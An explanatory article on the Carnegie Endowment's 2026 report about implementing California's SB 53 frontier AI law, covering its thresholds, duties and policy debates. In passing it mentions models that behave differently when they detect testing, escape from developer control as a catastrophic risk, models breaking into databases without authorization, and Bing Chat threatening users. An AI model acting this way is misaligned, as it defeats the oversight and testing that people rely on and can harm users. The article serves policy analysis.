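# "Trust but Verify": the Carnegie Endowment's study of implementing California's frontier AI law

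## The report and the law it examines

On 10 November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, published *Trust but Verify*, a report by Scott Singer and twelve co-writers on how to implement California's frontier AI law. The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. "Frontier" models are the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. California was the first state to enact a law specifically on their safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

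SB 53 lets developers decide how to assess and manage the worst risks rather than setting a standard for how safe a model must be. It requires the largest developers to publish those decisions and keep to them, and it requires developers to report certain accidents to the state. Under this "trust but verify" arrangement, others check what developers disclose. Singer and colleagues present it as a way out of an evidence dilemma, in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or be too late if they wait.

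### The writers and their readers

Singer, the lead writer, is a fellow in Carnegie's technology program. Five of the twelve people in the writing group also did their work at Carnegie: Jon Bateman, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Ian Klaus, Scott Kohler and Alasdair Phillips-Robins. The other seven are Michael Chen, Stephen Clare, Nada Madkour of the University of California, Berkeley, Conrad Stosz of the research lab Transluce, Kevin Wei and Sophie Williams of the research group GovAI, and Marta Ziosi. The five members of the advisory group are Dean Ball, Jason Elliott, Mark Ghilarducci, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Philip Zelikow of Stanford.

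Six of these people have changed jobs, according to notes beside their names in the Carnegie report. Three of the new employers have a direct connection to the report's subject. Chen, who did his part at the University of Oxford, now works at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. Cuéllar has moved from Carnegie to Anthropic, and Ball from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, to OpenAI. Both companies build frontier models. Clare and Phillips-Robins have joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and Ziosi has moved from an Oxford research program to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society. The notes indicate that all six did their work on the report, or at least began it, before changing jobs.

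An older connection probably matters more. Cuéllar was one of three leaders of the state working group whose 2025 report supplied the principles for SB 53, and Singer was a lead writer of that report, as he disclosed in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). So the Carnegie report is a manual by people who helped design the approach. It is more useful for learning how they think the law should work than for judging whether California should have chosen a different kind of law.

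The report has three parts. Part 1, "Foregrounding", is for readers who want a general understanding. It covers the logic of the law, previews the statutory requirements and draws lessons for frontier AI policy more broadly. Parts 2 and 3, "Foundations" and "Frontiers", go through the approach one component at a time. The introduction to each chapter explains why a component matters, how SB 53 reflects it and what trade-offs it brings, so readers can follow the core argument from the introductions alone. The rest of each chapter is a reference for those implementing the law, and Singer and colleagues admit that some of their questions will stay unresolved.

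### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is California's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models whose training took 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, lists its provisions. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors and have safety protocols in place before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have issued guidance and set audit standards, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a model covered by the bill.

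*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) recounts the bitter fight over the bill. Opponents called the fears behind it alarmist and warned of damage to open models and American competitiveness. Supporters replied that it mostly required companies to do what they had already promised.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quoted at length, he accepted the need for safety rules and even for a California-only approach. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of where people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

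He then commissioned a working group to supply some. Its leaders were Cuéllar, then president of Carnegie, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June, with principles that they rooted in "an ethos of 'trust but verify'". (This is a different document from the Carnegie report of November 2026, though the overlap in people and slogans makes it easy to confuse the two.)

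Singer and colleagues write that the June 2025 report was the first to outline the "trust but verify" approach, but the phrase is slightly older. In October 2024, days after SB 1047 was vetoed, Kohler and Klaus urged legislators to preserve that bill's "trust but verify" approach. The same label now describes SB 53, which lacks SB 1047's yearly outside audits and shutdown requirement, so the label alone is a poor guide to how much verification a law contains.

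Wiener's new bill set out to carry over some of the working group's recommendations, and it shrank on the way. According to the Assembly committee, amendments meant to answer the bill's opponents:

- removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030;
- raised the revenue line for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
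- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers;
- dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries for the state.

By then Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it. Of the provisions cut from the bill, the audits were the most relevant to the "verify" in the study's title, because an outside auditor would have had a duty to test a developer's account of itself.

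Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office said the law responded to the working group's recommendations. The group's three leaders were more measured, saying in a joint statement that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

Newsom's objection about size also applies to SB 53. The new law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and, for its fullest duties, replaces SB 1047's test of training cost with one of company revenue. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risk and that further legislation might then be necessary. The two bills differ mainly in how much they demand of developers. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a first offense under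 SB 1047 could have cost the developer about $10 million and a repeat offense about $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

California may yet return to a stricter approach. On 18 November 2026, eight days after the Carnegie report appeared, the governor's office announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that it had recommendations for mandatory standards, compulsory third-party oversight and emergency shutdown authority. These are proposals, and two of them resemble parts of the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

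### What the law means by catastrophic risk

Most of the duties in SB 53 depend on one term. In the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or releasing it, will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size and kind. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or else cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

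- give expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or its user.

The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and from harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

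The exclusion for public information follows from the working group's advice to policymakers to focus on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. In the Assembly committee's example, a search engine can point someone to papers on the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can pull the material together and guide the person through making a new one.

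This definition is narrow, in large part because the harm must come from a single incident. If a model contributed to a thousand deaths, each through an unrelated conversation, none of the incidents would reach the threshold. The oversight condition narrows the definition further. If a criminal directed a model through every step of a $2 billion cyberattack, the model would arguably have meaningful human supervision, so the attack would fit the second item on the list poorly. A court might read the words differently, and no ruling is available to settle the question.

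The definition is slightly wider in the statute's whistleblower provisions, which refer to foundation models, the broader class of general-purpose models, with no minimum computing power. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore be protected when reporting a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company would not have to address that model in its public documents.

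### Who owes what

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which is a foundation model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The table lists each tier's obligations under the enacted text.

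| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | The public | Continuous, with a review at least once a year; material changes, with reasons, go online within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on use | All frontier developers | The public | No later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
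| Add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Same as above |
| Send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning use of a model inside the company | Large frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives Cal OES in writing |
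| Report critical safety incidents, which are serious events of four listed kinds | All frontier developers | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers; large ones also as to their compliance with their frameworks | Everyone | Always, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith |
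| Describe and justify any redactions in published documents, and keep the full text | All frontier developers | The public | On publication; the full text for five years |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing employees who work on safety risks and report a danger or a violation; tell them their rights | All frontier developers | Those employees | Always; notice on permanent display or in writing once a year |
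| Run an anonymous internal channel for such reports | Large frontier developers | The same employees | Always, with monthly updates to the person who reported |

Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. Commentators have sometimes described this more narrowly as a duty of large developers, as Singer and Phillips-Robins did a little over two weeks after the signing. The clause on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers, so it provides no fine for a smaller developer that breaks the law by failing to report an incident.

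Three state bodies share the work. Cal OES receives the confidential material. Its page on the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA) links to a secure portal where developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries, and where the public can report incidents. The agency's California Cybersecurity Integration Center hosts the page. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff who need to know. From 1 January 2027, it must also report yearly on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. It can designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for the state's own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

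The Attorney General enforces the law and is the only one who can sue for its civil penalties. Safety employees can take concerns to the Attorney General's office, which must publish an anonymized yearly report on their disclosures starting in 2027.

The Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It took public comments for the first round until June 2026, through a form on its page about the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

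SB 53 overrides any city or county rule from 2025 onward that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but only if the legislature funds the work.

### The choices still open

The Carnegie report came out less than two months before the first January 2027 deadline, while much of the state's practice was still unsettled. In the introduction, Singer and colleagues identify three early design choices that they expect to shape how California manages AI risk for years.

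One question is which companies the policy should cover. The statute sets numerical thresholds, but the Department of Technology will review them every year, and the legislature can change them.

The law also leaves open how detailed a frontier AI framework should be. It lists ten subjects that a framework must address, from the thresholds a company uses for dangerous capabilities to the security of unreleased models, but sets no standard for how much a developer must write about any of them or how specific the writing must be.

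The last is how to triage information about incidents. Cal OES must review every report that a developer files, and it may review reports from the public. It may also pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. The statute leaves it to the agency to decide which reports deserve attention first and which are serious enough to pass on.

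## The argument for trusting developers and checking them

All three choices depend on a theory of how a state can govern a technology that its developers understand better than the state does. In their introduction, Singer and colleagues give that theory in a few sentences. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late rules may leave people exposed to serious harm.
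2. Frontier developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law should let them design their own risk management.
3. If developers must disclose what they do and why, later policymakers will have better evidence.
4. Government bodies can check what developers say about the risks and about how well their precautions work.
5. Disclosure with verification is therefore a good first step, though not a complete policy.

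The conclusion is modest, and a reader can accept it without thinking well of AI companies. But it depends on the two claims that are hardest to defend, that disclosure produces useful evidence and that somebody can check it.

### The evidence dilemma

The argument starts with the evidence dilemma. Early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting might leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* quotes this account from the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, where the term originated. Governments set up that scientific review after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it.

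Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, made the first half more specific by warning that hasty action can entrench policies that do not work. Singer and colleagues use nearly the same words, but the Carnegie report is not independent support for the diagnosis, because Stephen Clare was a lead writer of the international report and Singer was in its writing group.

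Even so, the diagnosis is plausible. Major laws take years to write, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, which may age badly. Developers now also improve results by using more computing power when a model answers, which such a threshold does not count. SB 53 has a threshold based on training computing power.

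Waiting can also entrench problems. According to the working group's history of the early internet, researchers were calling for better computer security by 1976, when the network still served a small and trusting community. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but left the basic design alone. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant only to count connected machines. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The security gaps remained even after the network went from defense project to commercial service. This precedent is awkward for an argument that begins with the danger of acting too soon.

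The evidence has also changed since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Singer and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into external databases without authorization. Policymakers therefore no longer have to make decisions about cyberattacks without evidence. The dilemma fits biological weapons better, since nobody wants to wait for a documented case.

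### What developers know

Bengio and colleagues trace the difficulty to four sources: gaps in the science, information that only developers have, market failures, and institutions too slow to keep up. SB 53 mainly addresses the gap in information. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development, and how their models did in internal tests. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so outsiders cannot simply build their own to check. Developers also have more capable systems in-house than the public can use.

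However, a company cannot disclose what it does not know. Researchers still cannot reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer, and tests before release do not reliably reveal dangerous abilities, partly because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The working group called developers on their own "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". It wanted outside evaluators as well, because they are more numerous and varied than a company's staff and have no commercial stake in the result.

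We also can't infer developers' motives from their expertise. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and many of the people an accident would hurt are not its customers. Developers' greater knowledge is a good reason to ask them questions, but their answers still need to be checked. The working group used history to show why.

### Tobacco, oil and seat belts

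By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal warning label, introduced in 1966, was a single line. The companies had lobbied for the short version, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. Lawsuits revealed what the companies knew, and they settled those suits in 1998 at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

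The oil companies are a closer match for AI because much of what they knew came from projections. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modeled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, by the working group's account. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down climate risk, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The working group concluded that the state should draw on an industry's expertise but have third parties check its claims. The oil case supports both recommendations, because the industry forecast warming well but played down the risk in public.

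These cases are more limited as evidence about AI. The working group said it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies, many of which publish safety frameworks and acknowledge the need for transparency. Some people who commented on its draft called AI companies more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies had been. The cases prove that companies with private knowledge can mislead the public for decades, but they don't show how often this happens, because they are famous for the concealment having come to light. AI companies did lobby, as the earlier industries had, over how much they would have to disclose. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 lost provisions after pressure from technology companies.

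A bigger difference is that an AI company may not know the truth about its own systems. An inspector who read the tobacco companies' files in 1960 would have found the truth there, but an AI company's files might be written honestly and still be wrong because its tests missed something. Checking an AI developer therefore has to include new testing, as well as comparing what the company says in public with what it says in private.

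The working group also described pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as successes. The United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt, and American carmakers did not become less competitive as a result. But all three are rules about what companies may sell or must build, so they are better evidence for binding safety standards, which SB 53 lacks, than for disclosure.

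### Who chooses what to measure

Even if every developer discloses honestly, the evidence may still be lopsided, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Some harms are easy to measure. For example, a developer can train a model not to make hostile remarks about a group of people and confirm the result with a simple test. Subtler bias in how the model describes the same people persists and is harder to detect. Unprecedented harms leave no data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for instance, launched successfully nine times, then exploded after its tenth launch.

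Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a developer that published only those scores would have reported truthfully but missed the increase in errors.

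Companies also choose what to leave out. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause, according to Casper and colleagues. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the working group used, scored 14 major developers on openness. They averaged 47% for disclosure about risks, but only 15% for disclosure about what happens once a model is in use, which is where harm would show up.

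Disclosures can also change without readers noticing. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of it. The accounts missed 64% of the material changes by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one that accepted vague mentions. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave those out than changes that strengthened one. An AI model and one human researcher did the coding, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The figures also describe companies' habits rather than violations of SB 53, since companies began publishing such frameworks before the law existed. The law would not necessarily end this practice, because it requires a company to give reasons for a material change but not to list everything that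 changed.

Mandatory disclosure, which Casper and colleagues favor, is a partial answer to these problems. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing attorney may later find what they wrote. A duty to document risks removes the option of leaving them unwritten, and lets courts and the public judge whether the company took care. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for policymakers to set up developer reporting that generates evidence. Disclosure helps less when the duty is vague, because a company that picks its own tests can then meet it with tests it expects to pass.

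### Evidence as a reason for delay

Casper and colleagues object mainly to making regulation wait for strong evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-writers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" rules. Casper and colleagues reply that tobacco and fossil fuel interests made the same demand to delay regulation. They print part of a 2024 letter to Newsom from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, next to 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking, but it proves little about whether the letter was right, because honest skeptics also ask for evidence.

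They also object that five of the seventeen writers had industry ties that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, a co-leader of the California working group.

Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They argue that thin evidence may justify delaying substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces evidence. SB 53 contains much of what they asked for. It includes versions of several of the 15 measures they list, such as internal risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but it does not require assessment by an independent third party.

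The other camp has moved closer as well. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as draw on it. They added three names to the 2024 list, Chayes, Cuéllar and Singer, all from the California working group. By the summer of 2025, both sides supported rules that produce evidence. That still leaves open how much evidence a state needs before it sets a binding safety standard, and demands for more evidence could delay one.

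California's record so far gives that worry only limited support. In November 2026, the governor's office announced recommendations for stricter rules. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, they stemmed from an order Newsom gave that September, less than a year after he signed SB 53. So disclosure did not stop the state from considering stricter rules. It is less clear that disclosure prompted the recommendations, because Cal OES does not have to publish its first yearly incident report until 2027.

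### If the checks are weak

Without checks, the public has only the companies' word, and there are reasons to doubt the checks. Moses notes that no California law requires developers to undergo an audit. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), outsiders have little way to confirm a company's report about its internal use of AI except through what the company chooses to reveal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies and gave all of them zero for committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap, but Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects. Lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still learning what evaluators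 do, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

SB 53 would still forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the published frameworks would still form a written record. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* concludes that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can go back to that record if a claim turns out to be false. This is a fair point, but a record deters a company when it expects somebody to check it soon, and the tobacco companies' record came out only after decades of litigation.

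Some scholars call disclosure that leads to no real improvement "transparency washing." The working group's answer was to make disclosures public, so that journalists, academics and civil society could use them, and to plan in advance how to act on what they contain. SB 53 makes many of the disclosures public but doesn't prescribe a response to alarming ones.

Singer and colleagues reply that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and might then improve explosively fast. Their reply is less reassuring if these further measures come late. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cite some estimates that recursive self-improvement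 could arrive as soon as the summer of 2027, though they think it premature to give up on policy. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, so a law passed in 2027 would ordinarily start in January 2028.

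## Which developers and models are covered

SB 53 can only produce evidence about the companies it covers. It identifies them by the computing power used to develop a model and the developer's revenue. The legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and these two measures are rough proxies for a model's danger and the developer's means to manage it.

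### The two tests

The compute test applies to the model. A general-purpose model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. The count includes the original training run and, according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

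A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it intends to use more computing power than the law's threshold. Its safety staff have whistleblower protection from that day, but the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it releases the model.

A large frontier developer is one that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, so a conglomerate can't escape the revenue test by putting its AI lab in a subsidiary with no sales. Revenue from outside AI counts too, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer from the start. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a lab whose sales rose from $200 million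 in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until the end of 2027.

A developer that meets only the compute test has basic duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing a short transparency report for each new model. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) points out that these duties apply even to a company with no revenue yet. The framework, risk summaries and possible fines apply only to developers that also meet the revenue test. Revenue alone does not trigger any duties, so a company with $50 billion in sales and a model just under the compute threshold has none under SB 53.

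### A worked example

Training compute is usually estimated by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters in the model and by the number of tokens in its training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token, about two when the model processes the token and about four when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the estimate includes only those.

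The following figures are illustrative and don't describe a real model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the model is not a frontier model. The developer then spends another 7 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

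3.6 × 10^25 + 7 × 10^25 = 1.06 × 10^26 operations

The model is now over the line by 6%, although a rule that counted only the original run would have missed it easily.

A margin that thin depends on how the developer counts. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempted answers, which may take up a good part of the computing. If generating them took 4 × 10^25 operations and the developer left those out, the total would fall to 6.6 × 10^25. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the attempts, but it prescribes no counting method and has no rule for computing used to generate artificial training data. Developers do the calculation themselves and don't have to publish the result, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer has correctly classified a model near the threshold.

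### Four hard cases

A lab that has raised $3 billion from investors and sold $10 million worth of services becomes a frontier developer if it trains a model past the compute threshold. It is not a large one, however capable the model is, because money from investors is not ordinarily revenue. It therefore needs no framework and can't be fined. If a company with enough revenue controls the lab, the lab does count as large, because the parent's revenue is included. SB 53 doesn't define control, so the Attorney General could argue in court that a technology giant with a 40% stake and an exclusive contract controls the lab.

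It is harder to tell whether the law covers small models derived from large ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a big one. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the small model can inherit much of the big one's behavior at a fraction of the cost. If training the small model from scratch took 10^24 operations, its count is 10^24, because nothing in the definition adds the operations used to train the big model. The developer needn't publish a transparency report for the small model or include it in a framework, and reporting an incident that involves it is voluntary. Pruning, which cuts parts out of the big model, probably leads to a different result, because the developer is modifying an existing model and the original training run still counts. The law could therefore treat two small models with the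 same abilities differently because of how their developers made them. New York's law at first covered distilled models, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026.

The wording is least clear for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Suppose one company trains such a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and a second company trains it further with 5 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 suggests that it is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold, and neither company did that alone. The model would then have no frontier developer, and nobody would have obligations under the law for it.

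A court could avoid this by counting the first company's operations toward the second company's total. But a startup that spent a few thousand dollars adjusting somebody else's frontier model would then become a frontier developer, which is also awkward. Counting only a company's own operations seems closer to the law's wording, but the question is open. It is also unclear whether a company that releases an open-weight frontier model must report incidents involving copies that others have modified.

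The definitions do not depend on where a developer is located, so a Chinese or French lab that crosses the compute threshold is a frontier developer under the statute. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe the transparency report as due when a company releases a model in California, but the statute's text does not include that condition. Whether the state could enforce the law against a lab with no office, assets or customers in California depends on general rules about the jurisdiction of its courts, which SB 53 does not change.

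The compute test may exempt such a lab anyway. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, fell below the compute threshold. Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found those models far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Falling costs

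The 10^26 threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to Maldonado, no model on the market had reached it then, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Cheaper computing explains part of that growth. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the price of a training run of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Falling prices would have removed models from SB 1047's coverage because the bill had a $100 million cost threshold. SB 53 has no cost threshold, so it covers more models as training gets cheaper.

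Better training methods, by contrast, can keep capable models below the compute threshold, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. The same article reports that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released in early 2025, with just under 10^26 operations at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. On those figures, the compute test would not have covered Claude 3.7, although it was a leading model from a leading lab.

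A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover ordinary models that used a lot of computing power while missing dangerous ones that used less. Critics made this objection to SB 1047, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary on later state bills. LawAI, a legal think tank, gave a similar warning in its comments on the California working group's draft report.

Failing to cover a dangerous model is worse than covering one that poses no catastrophic risk, because the dangerous model's developer would have no duty to tell the state when something went wrong. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" of frameworks, audits and reports, but that is a weak complaint against SB 53 in its present form. The law requires no audits, a company with less than $500 million in revenue needs no framework, and a company with more can afford to write one.

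### Other ways to draw the line

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists several alternatives to compute, including scores on capability tests, revenue, number of users and what people use a model for. Research spending is another option. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper on regulating companies instead of models argues that compute criteria may quickly go out of date and be hard for a regulator to revise. It proposes focusing on the large businesses behind the most powerful systems, as American law often does in banking and insurance.

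SB 53 provides some standards for comparing these options by directing the state to prefer definitions that a developer can apply early and that outsiders can verify.

| Trigger | Can a developer know early? | Can outsiders check? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly, since developers plan large runs | Only by estimate | Efficient and distilled models |
| Annual revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes for listed companies, less so for private ones | Well-funded labs with few sales |
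| Research spending | Yes, from the budget | Only if companies must report it | Cheap copies of expensive models |
| Number of users | No, not before release | Partly | Models in use only inside the company |
| Measured capability | No, not before training | Yes, with access to the model | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |

Capability is the closest of these to what worried the legislature. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a capability-based definition and update it regularly. But a company would learn whether the law applied only after paying for the training, and the answer would depend on tests that can miss dangerous abilities.

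The European Union combines the two approaches. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Third Way says the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold case by case, based on their capabilities. This seems better than California's rule, because most developers can tell from a number whether they are covered, and officials can handle the exceptions. It would also ease a fear that Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* attributes to critics, that of a "regulatory cliff" where a small increase in size brings a sudden set of duties. But it requires an agency with the power to designate models and enough skill to test them, and SB 53 gives no agency that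 power.

The revenue test would be easier to fix. If developers could also qualify for the upper tier through their research spending, the tier would include the lab with $3 billion from investors, and no one would have to measure what a model can do.

### Who can change the definitions

In its yearly advice on the definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology should aim to keep each one close to its purpose. "Frontier model" is meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" is meant to cover companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" is meant to cover those that are "well-resourced". "Well-resourced" is broader than revenue, so the department could propose a spending test without departing from the law's purpose. The yearly review does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety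 incident.

The department must consider international standards and federal rules, and must align with a federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. It must also take account of input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training or release, and that outsiders can verify. These aims favor a simple numerical threshold, but the department is also instructed to keep up with the frontier, which favors judgments about capability, so it will have to compromise between the two.

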